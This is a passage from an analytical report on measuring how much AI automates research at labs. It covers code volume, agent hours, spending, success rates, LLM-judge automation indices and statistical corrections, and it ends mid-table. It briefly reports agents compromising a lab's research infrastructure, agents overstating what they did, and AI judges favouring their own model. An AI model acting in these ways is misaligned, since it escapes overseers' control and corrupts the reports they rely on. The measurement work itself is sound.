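The uplift could also be below 2 if AI-written code is verbose enough. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.8, the figure from METR's trial, leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code and an uplift of 2.1. Dividing by 2.6, the top of the range, gives an uplift of 1.8. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the increase, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of it. The argument is reasonable, but researchers who no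 longer have time to read their agents' code may let it get more bloated.

Accounting for low-value code lowers the estimate further. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of the remaining increase might be nearly worthless. Anthropic would then have about 2.7 times as much useful code (8/(1.5 × 2)) and an uplift of 1.6. The model already accounts for some of this, because each extra line is worth less than the one before. But it assumes that people write code only when that's the best use of their time. They may also write it because working with agents is fun, or because code is output that managers can see.

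Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, lower than √8 because of these objections. Others at METR disagree with him. Any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis would raise the true figure.

Review is a good test of whether code and other work can replace each other. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms found that gains in coding did not fully reach output because review became the bottleneck. Anthropic has also found that its staff can't review code as fast as the company now produces it. It has Claude read every proposed change, and its own retrospective analysis found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If people still have to check for the rest, σ may be well below 1. In Kwa's model, a σ that low would require an implausibly large coding speedup to explain the eightfold rise, so low-value code seems a better explanation for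 part of it.

### Agent running time

OpenAI's ratio of agent running time to human labour was below 1 to 1 before June and 3.1 to 1 in mid-August. The Rundown AI reports that by OpenAI's November update, agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

That is about 46 hours of running time a day, equivalent to two agents working around the clock or six during office hours. More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. OpenAI's September report included agents started by other agents in these peaks. If a researcher sets four agents to find the same bug and keeps the first answer, the lab gets one bug fix, but the log records four times as many hours as it would for one agent.

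Wilmers and colleagues found that agent hours at Anthropic outnumbered employee hours by 6 to 1 in August. This ratio covers interactive agents, which work with a person, so it presumably leaves out automatic ones such as the code reviewer. It also covers the whole company, whereas OpenAI's ratio covers only research.

The ratio is hard to interpret because agents spend about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person. If the six hours include that time, agents worked only 1.2 hours for each hour an employee worked. Otherwise, they worked all six hours, and their sessions were open for 30. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article also describes the 80% as a share of delays, which would mean less idle time if sessions had few delays.

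Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer may cost almost nothing. The lab is limited by the attention of the person who has to answer. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and using agents to build those tools would add to the agent hours.

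### Tokens and spending

Token counts grow faster than any plausible measure of research. In a study of how its staff use Codex, OpenAI found that the median employee in its research department produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The Next Web reports a 13-fold increase for the company's lawyers, who almost certainly did not do 13 times as much legal work. It also points out that all the study's statistics come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

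In the same study, Codex accounted for 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). This figure compares Codex with ChatGPT and excludes human work, so it doesn't measure how much of the work AI did. Agents also use far more tokens than chatbots. If an employee has 20 chats that produce 500 tokens each and one agent session that produces 5 million, the agent accounts for 99.8% of the tokens, even if the chats were more useful.

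At outside customers' prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The 90th percentile was already above $7,000 in August, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's earlier chart as showing a median of about $150 in June. On that reading, the median doubled about four times in about four months, which is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

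Spending gives more weight to tokens from more expensive models, which may be a rough guide to how hard the work is. But the price of the same work can vary a lot. The creator of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, was billed $1.3 million for running 100 agents for a month. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the optimised cost at $300,000. A lab that made similar savings would appear to have cut its use of AI sharply. OpenAI also doesn't pay list prices to run its own models, so the $2,400 doesn't measure how much the company values a researcher's agents.

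OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. If some people in those roles rarely use agents, the median for people who run experiments would be higher than the median for the whole group.

### Success and human intervention

Success rates measure work done more closely, because they exclude runs that produce nothing. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each delegated task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. According to its November report, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

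If failed runs last as long as successful ones, more than half of the running time on these tasks goes to runs that fail or need help. Some of that time is still useful, because people can rescue a run by correcting the agent partway through.

Part of the rise may come from changes in what people delegate. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If a lab delegated equal numbers of the two, its success rate would be 52%. If it switched to four checks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% with the same agents. The lab could remove this effect by calculating each month's success rate for a fixed mix of tasks.

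OpenAI's September report left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rate. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 32 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 38, and the outcome of the other 30 is uncertain. The published rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Research has many tasks with uncertain outcomes, because it can take months to find out whether an analysis was right.

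Anthropic's rule is stricter about doubtful cases. A session counts as successful only if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic and OpenAI define both difficulty and success differently, so we can't conclude from this rate that Anthropic's agents were better than OpenAI's.

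Both measures also depend on people noticing mistakes. A researcher who reads everything an agent writes will correct it more often than one who glances at the result. If staff have more agents than they can supervise, interventions will fall and the success rate may rise even if the agents make as many mistakes as before. Checking a random sample of sessions recorded as successful a few weeks later would show how many really succeeded.

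### Experiments and requests for help

OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached their record in August, but the company also had much more computing power then than at the start of 2025. Researchers with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments without help from agents. Dividing by computing power would not fully correct for this, because researchers can also make each experiment smaller. The measure also leaves out people who run no experiments, so the average falls if agents help a few beginners run one each.

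August was also unusual because of new restrictions at OpenAI. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, then restricted its Astra model further in August. The computing power given to Astra-class models in the affected type of training fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Researchers therefore kept running experiments, though perhaps not the ones they most wanted, and a simple count wouldn't show whether an important experiment had been replaced by a substitute.

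OpenAI avoids several of these problems with one measure, the number of posts researchers make each day in a main internal channel for technical help. That number has fallen. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people.

This measure counts something people used to do for one another, so running more agents doesn't automatically change it. It doesn't measure how much research AI does, and better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could have caused part of the decline. But a lab could count similar events in other tasks, such as how often someone gets called at night to restart a training run.

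### When staff know what the lab counts

Meta and Amazon staff ran agents for no good reason once their employers ranked them by use. Nearly every measure a lab might publish has some equivalent:

| Measure | How to raise it without doing more research |
|---|---|
| Claude's share of code | Have Claude rewrite old files that work |
| Code per person | Merge automatic tests that nobody needs |
| Agent running time | Leave agents running overnight on trivial tasks |
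| Tokens or spending | Use the most expensive model for simple questions |
| Success without help | Delegate only easy tasks, or fix mistakes after the session ends |
| Experiments per person | Split one experiment into several small ones |

A few people can move an average more easily than a median. Suppose 500 researchers each use 8 agent-hours a day, and then ten of them start leaving 20 agents running day and night. The average rises from 8 hours to over 17, while the median stays at 8. OpenAI reports running time as an average and spending as a median, so a few enthusiasts could distort the running-time figure much more easily, even without cheating. In June, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile were already regularly using more than 60 agent-hours a day. But if the lab sets a target for everyone, the median will move too.

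Even at Anthropic, which doesn't reward lines of code, staff may notice which figures the company publishes and be tempted to raise them. A lab could reduce this temptation by keeping individual figures away from managers and by tracking several measures that are hard to raise together. If agents' running time doubles while merged changes and completed experiments stay flat, the lab should find out what the agents are doing.

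Usage records can be wrong even when nobody games them, because some tools aren't logged. OpenAI's logs have such gaps because its researchers keep switching to new tools. If a fifth of use happens in a tool that the lab doesn't log, adding that tool will raise recorded use by 25% with no change in actual use. Willison asks what caused a jump in OpenAI's median spending in late July. A new model, a change in habits or a change in logging could have caused it, and the chart doesn't show which. A lab could keep a dated list of the tools it logs and, whenever the list changes, publish one month's figures using both the old and new lists.

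## Rating work records with an AI judge

Telemetry shows how long agents ran and how much code they wrote, but not who was in charge of the work. Finding that out requires reading what people and agents wrote while they worked. No lab has the staff to read everyone's records, but an AI judge can. In September 2026 Anthropic used this approach for its R&D Automation Index, the source of the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D.

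### How Anthropic built the index

Anthropic constructed the index in four steps:

1. For each week of July, it randomly sampled 20% of the staff in the departments that do model R&D.
2. An AI agent reconstructed each person's week from Slack messages, documents and other internal records.
3. This produced about 15,000 tasks, which Anthropic arranged into a tree of 542 nodes and then froze. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), 378 of the nodes are categories at the finest level.
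4. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how far AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned automation levels from AL0 to AL5.

If Anthropic drew a new sample each week, about 59% of these staff would have been in at least one of four samples (1 − 0.8⁴). Because staff didn't have to fill in a form, the index avoids low response rates and false answers.

Anthropic (2026) had already used Claude in a similar way in January, for a report on how customers use its models. Claude answered a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how much autonomy the user gave the model and whether it succeeded. A transcript shows the whole exchange, but the judge for the index has to rely on partial evidence of a job, spread over several documents.

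In August, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 ("AI collaborates") or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3.

A task can reach AL4, where AI "leads", while a person still decides which direction the research should take, as long as the agent does the rest from a high-level request. This differs from the worry Wheatley describes, that AI will move from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions like that one. The absence of AL5 is ambiguous. If a lab requires a person to approve every restart of a training run, that task stays at AL4 even if the person approves every request without reading it.

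### What agreement with staff shows

Anthropic compared the judge's ratings with those of employees. The judge and an employee chose the same level 59% of the time, while two employees did so 35% of the time. The judge and the employee were within one level of each other 97% of the time.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply by being more consistent. Suppose each task has a typical level, which employees choose 59% of the time. They choose the level above 19% of the time, the level below 19% of the time, and a more distant level 3% of the time. A judge that always chooses the typical level will match an employee 59% of the time. Two employees will match each other only about 42% of the time (0.59² + 0.19² + 0.19²), because they must both choose the typical level or both miss it in the same way. If staff shared a misconception about what agents do,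 and the typical level was therefore wrong, the judge would still match them 59% of the time.

Real employees agreed even less than this, at 35%. Given the judge's two agreement figures, two employees should agree at least 42% of the time if everyone rated the same kinds of tasks independently and the judge had no special connection to the employee it was compared with. The gap could be due to chance if the check used 100 pairs of employees, but not if it used 1,000. If chance doesn't explain the gap, one of these assumptions must be wrong. For example, the judge may have read what an employee wrote on Slack about a task before that employee rated it, while a second employee knew the task only from a description. The judge would then be partly repeating the first employee's opinion.

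The 97% agreement within one level is weak evidence because the scale is short and most tasks fall in the middle of it. Suppose the judge and the employees each rated 26% of tasks AL4, 65% AL3 and 9% AL2, roughly as in the August results. If both assigned these ratings at random, they would differ by more than one level only when one chose AL4 and the other AL2, so they would be within one level 95% of the time. A judge that rated every task AL3 without reading anything would always be within one level and would match exactly 65% of the time.

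A chance-corrected statistic takes this into account. The most common is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two sets of ratings drawn at random from the distribution above would match exactly 50% of the time (0.26² + 0.65² + 0.09²), so the judge's 59% would give a kappa of only 0.18. If the judge and the employees each spread their ratings evenly over four levels, chance agreement would be 25% and the same 59% would give a kappa of 0.45. A weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, but only to the extent that they are closer than expected by chance.

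The employees' ratings must have been more spread out than the first distribution, because otherwise two employees would have agreed at least half the time. Either the tasks in the check were more varied than the lab's work as a whole, or employees use the scale differently from the judge. If employees use the scale differently, an index based on their ratings would give a different result.

Neither kappa nor the percentages show whether the judge rates too high or too low. Suppose the judge puts 26 of 100 tasks at AL4. If employees lower 15 of these to AL3 and raise 3 of the judge's AL3 tasks to AL4, they put 14% of tasks at AL4. If they lower 3 and raise 15, they put 38% there. Both results are compatible with all of Anthropic's figures for agreement between the judge and employees. A table of the judge's levels against employees' levels would show which result is closer to the employees'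 actual ratings, and an analyst could use it to correct the index.

### Claude judging Claude

The judge is a Claude model rating how much of the work Claude did. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Google's warning that AI judges can favour longer answers, give too much weight to formatting, and score related models more highly. Agents write long, tidy reports, while a researcher's decisive contribution might be a single message, such as "the gain is probably a bug in the data". A judge swayed by length would give the agent too much credit.

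The next Claude may not be a fairer judge. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased. We can't infer the size of the bias in Anthropic's index from this result, because the models in the study chose the better of two answers, while the index's judge decides who led a task.

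Errors can also enter before the judge sees anything. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one people had just published. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, and the article warns that AI will claim it can automate AI R&D when it can't. If an agent only ran someone else's experiment but reports that it "designed and validated" a method, the agent that reconstructs the week may copy this claim into the task description. The judge would then misrate the task even if it rated the description correctly.

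Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, therefore recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Three versions of Claude would probably be closer to making the same errors than to making independent ones. 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, says outsiders would need a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model to verify the index.

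Anthropic's own choices also affect the result, because it sets the rules for rating its own use of Claude. At least 64% of the work is at AL3, so if a slightly looser definition of "leads" moved one in ten of those tasks up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to more than 32%. The lab could also change the result unintentionally by upgrading the judge. To separate changes in the work from changes in the judge, it would have to rate the same set of records with the old and new models.

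There is also evidence that AI can be very good at checking research. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces a benchmark of how many errors AI systems find in papers evaluating public policies. In the version with one error per paper, the share found by the best systems rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. This makes it hard to argue that AI judges are too careless to rate work records. But those errors were in the text the systems read, whereas work records may contain no evidence of who led a task.

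A lab could build a similar test for automation levels. It could ask some staff to do ordinary tasks at levels agreed in advance, for example by directing AI step by step on one task and giving it only a general request on another. The agent and the judge would then process the usual Slack messages and documents without knowing which tasks were part of the test. This would measure how accurate the ratings are, whereas Anthropic's comparison measures only how well they agree with employees, who can also be wrong about what AI did.

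### Work that leaves no record

The judge can't rate a task that the first agent never found. Suppose AI leads 26% of the recorded work, but a fifth of the lab's work happens in conversation or in people's heads, and AI leads none of that. AI then leads only about 21% of all the work. The missing tasks would probably include many of the choices about research direction, for which people are still most responsible.

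Records can also omit work that agents did. A researcher who writes "I reran the comparison and it holds" may have asked an agent to do it. The first agent could detect this by checking the telemetry, but only if the lab logs the tool that the researcher used. Comparing levels with those that staff assign doesn't reveal missing tasks, because staff rate only the tasks they are shown. A better check would be to ask a few people to keep a diary for a week and see how many of their entries the first agent reconstructs.

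### Weights and earlier months

The index also depends on how much each category counts. Suppose a lab has only two:

| Category | Tasks | Human hours per task without AI | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting crashed training runs | 300 | 0.5 | AL4 |
| Choosing the next training recipe | 10 | 30 | AL2 |

AI leads 50% of the work if both categories count equally, 97% if every task counts equally, and 33% if the work is weighted by human hours. The 15,000 tasks fall into 378 categories, an average of about 40 each, but routine jobs will have many more than rare decisions.

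Giving each category a single level could also exaggerate small changes. Suppose the share of tasks that AI leads rises from 45% to 55% in every category. If the judge assigns each category the level of most of its tasks, the index jumps from 0% to 100%. Rating individual tasks and averaging the results would avoid this.

The rise from February to August is harder to measure than the August level, because the list of tasks comes from July. Some of July's tasks, such as checking the output of many agents at once, may hardly have existed in February. Others were probably not worth doing until agents made them less work. If the judge rates these tasks as unautomated in February, it will overstate the rise, but if it leaves them out, the two months will be compared on different sets of tasks. The February records may also contain less information about AI use, since people had less reason to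 mention which agent did what.

Forecasters are already relying on this trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and plausibly that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the February figure was 1%, a straight line through that and August's 26% reaches 51% the following February, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points reaches 92%. Every measurement of full autonomy (AL5) so far is zero, so it has no trend to extrapolate.

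The frozen list will also become outdated, like any fixed basket. If people move to new work that agents can't yet do, the index will keep rising as the old tasks become automated, even if AI's share of all current work stays the same. Anthropic could resample a few weeks of work each quarter and publish how much of it fits none of the 378 categories.

Anthropic expects its figures to change if the labs coordinate to slow down frontier development. A fall in the index could then reflect a policy decision, even though the models could still do the work.

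Some public criticism concerns what the index leaves out. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports investor Ben Horowitz's view that four conditions for models to build improved successors remain unmet. It also links to an article whose headline says the index doesn't test whether AI will beat researchers. The headline is correct, since a lab could hand over a task because the agent is better at it or because the agent is cheaper and good enough. But this is an objection to using the index as a forecast.

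### OpenAI's sorting of tokens

OpenAI used an AI classifier more narrowly, to sort the tokens that agents produce for researchers into Epoch AI's six phases. The classifier has to identify what a piece of text is for, but not who led the task. It works directly from agent logs, so nobody has to reconstruct a person's week from Slack.

But the denominator includes only what agents wrote, so the results show how agents' output is divided among the phases, not how much of each phase AI does. Suppose agents make ten decisions in a month, using 1,000 tokens for each, and write ten programs, using 500,000 tokens for each. Deciding then accounts for 0.2% of their tokens, whether those ten decisions were all the decisions the lab made or only a hundredth of them.

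The small share of tokens that OpenAI's agents spent on high-level planning is therefore weak evidence that people still do the planning. OpenAI's interviews, in which researchers criticised the agents' judgement, are better evidence. Changes in token shares are also hard to interpret. If a new model writes twice as much code for the same program, the share of tokens spent on making decisions falls even if agents make as many decisions as before.

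The token shares would be more useful alongside the data on researchers' time in OpenAI's November report. If a larger share of agents' tokens went to analysis, researchers spent fewer hours on it, and the lab completed as many analyses as before, agents would probably be taking over that work. If researchers' hours stayed the same, the agents might only be producing more analysis for people to read.

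## Combining answers, records and checks

A lab that has both survey answers and usage records can compare them, and research on phones and social media suggests that they will often disagree. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) covers studies that both asked people how much they used digital media and logged their use. Across 66 comparisons, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, so reported use explained only about 14% (0.38²) of the variance in logged use.

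The averages were unreliable too. In 49 comparisons, the average answer was within 5% of the logged average only three times, too high 23 times and too low 23 times. Overall, people reported 1.21 times as much use as the logs recorded, but the 95% range runs from 0.94 to 1.54, so a lab couldn't use this ratio to correct its own survey.

People's answers can correlate closely with logs and still be far off on average. In one of the studies, which had 45 participants, the correlation was 0.87, but people reported an average of 73 minutes and the logs showed 4. From answers like these, a lab could tell which researchers use agents most, but its estimate of total use would be about 18 times too high.

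People have trouble estimating their media use partly because it comes in many short episodes, mixed with other activities. Researchers who glance at four agents between meetings have the same difficulty estimating their AI use. Logs also contain errors, such as background activity counted as use, but Parry and colleagues still expect them to be less biased than memory.

There is less evidence about AI users, though *LLMs as Oracles* and METR's 2025 trial both found errors in what people reported. METR notes that surveys have generally found larger productivity gains from AI than field experiments have. But most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better tools could explain some of the gap.

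### When two sources share a mistake

Triangulation means estimating one quantity from several sources whose errors have different causes. The sources have to measure the same thing, so a survey of who launched experiments can't be used to check records of who chose which experiments to run.

The condition about causes matters just as much. If two sources each have a typical error of 10 points, and their errors have correlation r, then their average has a typical error of 10 × √((1 + r)/2), and the typical gap between them is 10 × √(2(1 − r)).

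| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average | Typical gap between the sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 points | 14 points |
| 0.5 | 8.7 points | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 9.5 points | 6 points |
| 1 | 10 points | 0 points |

When two sources share errors, they agree more closely, but the second adds less information. A lab that treats close agreement as proof of accuracy will therefore be most overconfident when its sources share most of their errors.

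This could easily happen with a survey and an AI judge. Suppose agents led 20% of a lab's tasks last month, but team leads' Slack messages announcing successes often credit the agent with work that a person had to rescue halfway through. The judge reads these messages and puts 30% of tasks at AL4. Staff use the same messages to remind themselves what they did when they fill in the survey, and their answers come to 31%. The lab announces that the two methods agree to within a point, but both are at least 10 points too high.

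The lab would do better to compare the survey with transcripts of the agents' sessions, which contain every instruction a person typed. Transcripts miss what happened off screen, but exaggerated claims on Slack don't affect them. The lab could also check whether the judge and the survey agree much more closely on tasks that someone had announced than on tasks nobody had mentioned. If so, both probably reflect the announcements.

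Asking the same people again doesn't provide an independent source either. The median respondent in METR's survey put the increase in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR would like to survey these people again and compare their predictions with their later reports. The comparison might make them more careful, but someone who is equally overoptimistic in both years will still appear accurate.

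### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

Experts can examine a few hundred tasks much more closely than thousands. If the lab picks those tasks at random, it can compare the experts' ratings with the judge's to estimate the judge's average error, then correct the judge's total for that error.

Suppose a lab's judge rates 15,000 tasks and finds that AI led 26% of them, figures similar to those in Anthropic's index. Experts then rate a random 300 of those tasks without seeing the judge's ratings.

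| | Experts: AI led | Experts: AI did not lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: AI led | 49 | 29 | 78 |
| Judge: AI did not lead | 17 | 205 | 222 |
| Total | 66 | 234 | 300 |

The judge says that AI led 78 of the 300, and the experts say 66, so the judge is 12 tasks, or 4 points, too high. The corrected estimate for all 15,000 tasks is 26 − 4 = 22%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this method prediction-powered inference in their paper of that name:

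estimate = (judge's average over all tasks) − (judge's average error in the expert sample)

They point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. The result is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the 300 tasks represent the rest and nobody used them to build the judge. If the lab keeps rewording the judge's instructions until its ratings match the experts', the 300 tasks will make the judge look better than it is on the other 14,700. The lab should adjust the instructions using a separate set of tasks.

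If the 15,000 tasks are all the work the lab wants to describe, the standard error is about

√((d − b²)/n)

where d is the share of tasks on which the judge and the experts disagree, b is the judge's average error, and n is the number of tasks the experts examined. Here they disagree on 46 of 300 tasks, or 15%, and the standard error is 2.2 points. If they disagreed on only 8%, it would be 1.6 points. The experts' ratings alone would give √(0.22 × 0.78/300), or 2.4 points.

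With 15% disagreement, the judge's 15,000 ratings improve precision only as much as having the experts examine another 40 tasks. With 8% disagreement, the ratings improve precision as much as about 360 extra tasks would. If disagreement went above roughly 17%, the lab would get a more precise answer by ignoring the judge.

*PPI++* (2023) avoids this last problem by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

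estimate = (experts' average) + λ × (judge's average over all tasks − judge's average in the expert sample)

If λ is 0, the lab uses only the experts, and if λ is 1, the formula is the same as before. The method picks the λ that minimises the variance, so its estimate is essentially never worse than at either extreme. In this example, λ is about 0.55 and the standard error falls from 2.2 to 1.9 points.

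An older correction comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who worked out in 1978 how to estimate the frequency of a disease from an imperfect screening test. It uses the test's sensitivity (here, the share of AI-led tasks that the judge recognises) and its specificity (the share of other tasks that it correctly rules out):

estimate = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

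The sensitivity is 49/66, or 74%, and the specificity is 205/234, or 88%, so the estimate is (0.26 + 0.876 − 1)/(0.742 + 0.876 − 1), which is again 22%. But dividing by 0.618 magnifies the noise in the two error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference in large samples. In this example, the method is even less precise than the experts alone.

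| Method | Standard error if judge and experts disagree on 15% | If they disagree on 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| The same with a tuned λ | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies Rogan and Gladen's correction to AI judges and proposes a way to choose the experts' tasks that narrows the range. The correction is useful mainly because a lab can save experts' time by measuring the error rates once and reusing them. It could measure them on test tasks that staff had done at levels agreed in advance.

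Reusing error rates is risky because they can change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. He summarises a judge's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and is 0 for a judge that guesses. The judges had J values of only 0.09 and 0.18 on one model's answers, and 0.38 and 0.53 on the other's. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

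A lab that compares two months could make the same mistake. With a specificity of 88%, the judge would label 12% of tasks as AI-led even if AI led none. Anthropic's judge labeled less than 1% that way in February. Putting 1% into the formula with the invented August error rates gives about minus 18%, an impossible share, so a judge that produced both results must have had different error rates in the two months. The lab therefore needs a new expert sample for every period it compares, and another whenever it changes the judge.

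### Sampling people, and doubting the experts

These standard errors assume that the experts' 300 tasks are a random selection from all 15,000. It would be more convenient to pick 30 people and examine ten tasks each, because an expert who has understood one task by a researcher will understand the next one faster. But the judge may make the same mistake throughout a person's work, perhaps because that person never mentions agents in writing. If ρ is the correlation between errors on the same person's tasks and m is the number of tasks per person, the variance grows by a factor of

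1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 30 people each supply ten tasks and the correlation between tasks from the same person (ρ) is 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large as it would be with 300 independent tasks. The standard error rises from 2.2 points to 3.7, and the 300 tasks give only as much precision as about 107 independent ones. Sampling one task from each of 300 people avoids this.

The same applies to the judge's own sample. If the 15,000 tasks came from 300 people in a much larger lab, 50 from each, the judge's average would have a standard error of 1.2 points instead of 0.4, however carefully the experts worked.

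All of these corrections also treat the experts' ratings as the truth. Suppose experts miss 10% of the tasks that AI led and wrongly say it led 10% of the others. If AI really led 15% of tasks, the experts would report 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 22%, and prediction-powered inference would reproduce that figure. The mistakes don't cancel out, because the tasks AI didn't lead far outnumber the ones it did.

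A lab can reduce the problem by having two experts rate each task independently and a third decide when they disagree. If each expert is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the final rating is wrong 2.8% of the time and the 22% falls to 17%. Experts at the same lab may make the same mistakes, though, and their agreement doesn't rule this out. Anthropic's employees chose the same automation level for a task only 35% of the time, so a lab should expect to spend time defining "leads" before the ratings are informative.

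### Telling staff about the checks

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the bogus pipeline, a way of getting honest answers by deceiving people. Participants were attached to a machine that supposedly measured their true attitudes. It couldn't, but the experimenters made it convincing by having it reproduce some opinions they had secretly copied from a form the participants had filled in earlier. Participants then had to predict what the machine would show about more sensitive opinions. In 1993 Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed 31 published studies and found that the method made people give less socially desirable answers.

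A frontier lab has real records, so it could truthfully warn staff that reviewers will compare one diary in ten with the agent logs, and then do so. A fake machine would be unlikely to fool people who build AI systems, and staff who discovered the trick would have good reason to distrust the next survey.

Höglinger and Jann's dice games suggest that announced checks might make answers more accurate, since direct questions gave an accurate rate of cheating only in the game where the software had recorded the rolls. But the two games differed in other ways, so the recording may not explain the difference in accuracy.

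If a check is announced, staff may use agents differently because they expect someone to look, as Almog's freelancers did. They may also copy the logs instead of reporting what happened. For example, a researcher who overruled an agent in conversation with a colleague might still write that the agent led, because the transcript seems to show it. Survey answers then match the logs more closely but are less independent of them. The lab can estimate the total effect by reminding a random half of the staff about the check, though a difference between the halves could come from greater honesty, greater care or copying.

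### Taking AI away at random

Logs and experts can show who led a task, but not what a researcher would have produced without AI, which a lab needs to know to measure uplift. METR suggested taking AI away from some respondents for a month to find out what access is worth to them. A lab could also use this method to measure value uplift directly.

A lab could ask everyone to estimate their uplift from AI and list their plans for the coming month, then randomly assign 40 people to work without AI and 40 to continue as usual. Reviewers from outside the teams would score the value of what each person produced. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a logarithmic scale, meaning that they typically vary by a factor of 1.8, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.6 × √(2/40), or 0.13. With a true uplift of 1.5, the 95% range would run from about 1.15 to 1.95. That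 would rule out the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, but the true gain could still be small or nearly twofold.

The lab could then compare the result with the estimates the same people gave beforehand. If those estimates averaged 3, the difference would show how far its own staff had honestly misjudged, and the lab would not have to rely on a figure from 16 open-source developers.

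The experiment would reduce a lab's output only slightly. If the uplift is 1.5, each person without AI loses a third of a month's output. For 40 people that is about 13 person-months, or 0.6% of a quarter's work for a staff of 800. If the uplift is 4, the loss is 30 person-months, or 1.25%. METR expects such experiments to get more expensive as working without AI takes relatively more effort, but detecting a bigger effect takes fewer people.

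The result is harder to interpret. People without AI can postpone the tasks that need it until the month is over, so the lab should also look at what they do in the following month. Colleagues can run agents for them, which is a reason to withdraw access from whole teams, though this makes the estimate less precise. Researchers who must work by hand on code that agents wrote may also be slower than they were before agents existed. The experiment therefore measures how much the lab would lose if AI disappeared now, which may be more than it has gained from AI.

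### A protocol for 800 research staff

Suppose a lab with 800 research staff wants to measure the share, weighted by human hours, of a fixed basket of tasks that is at AL4 or above each quarter. It could combine the methods as follows.

| Part | What the lab does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Gives every person one random week in the quarter | Whether a few enthusiasts or one unusual week distort the total |
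| Time diary | Asks for each day's tasks, hours and automation levels | What work the records miss |
| Log matching | Compares diaries with agent logs | Whether staff forget or hide agent use, and whether the logs have gaps |
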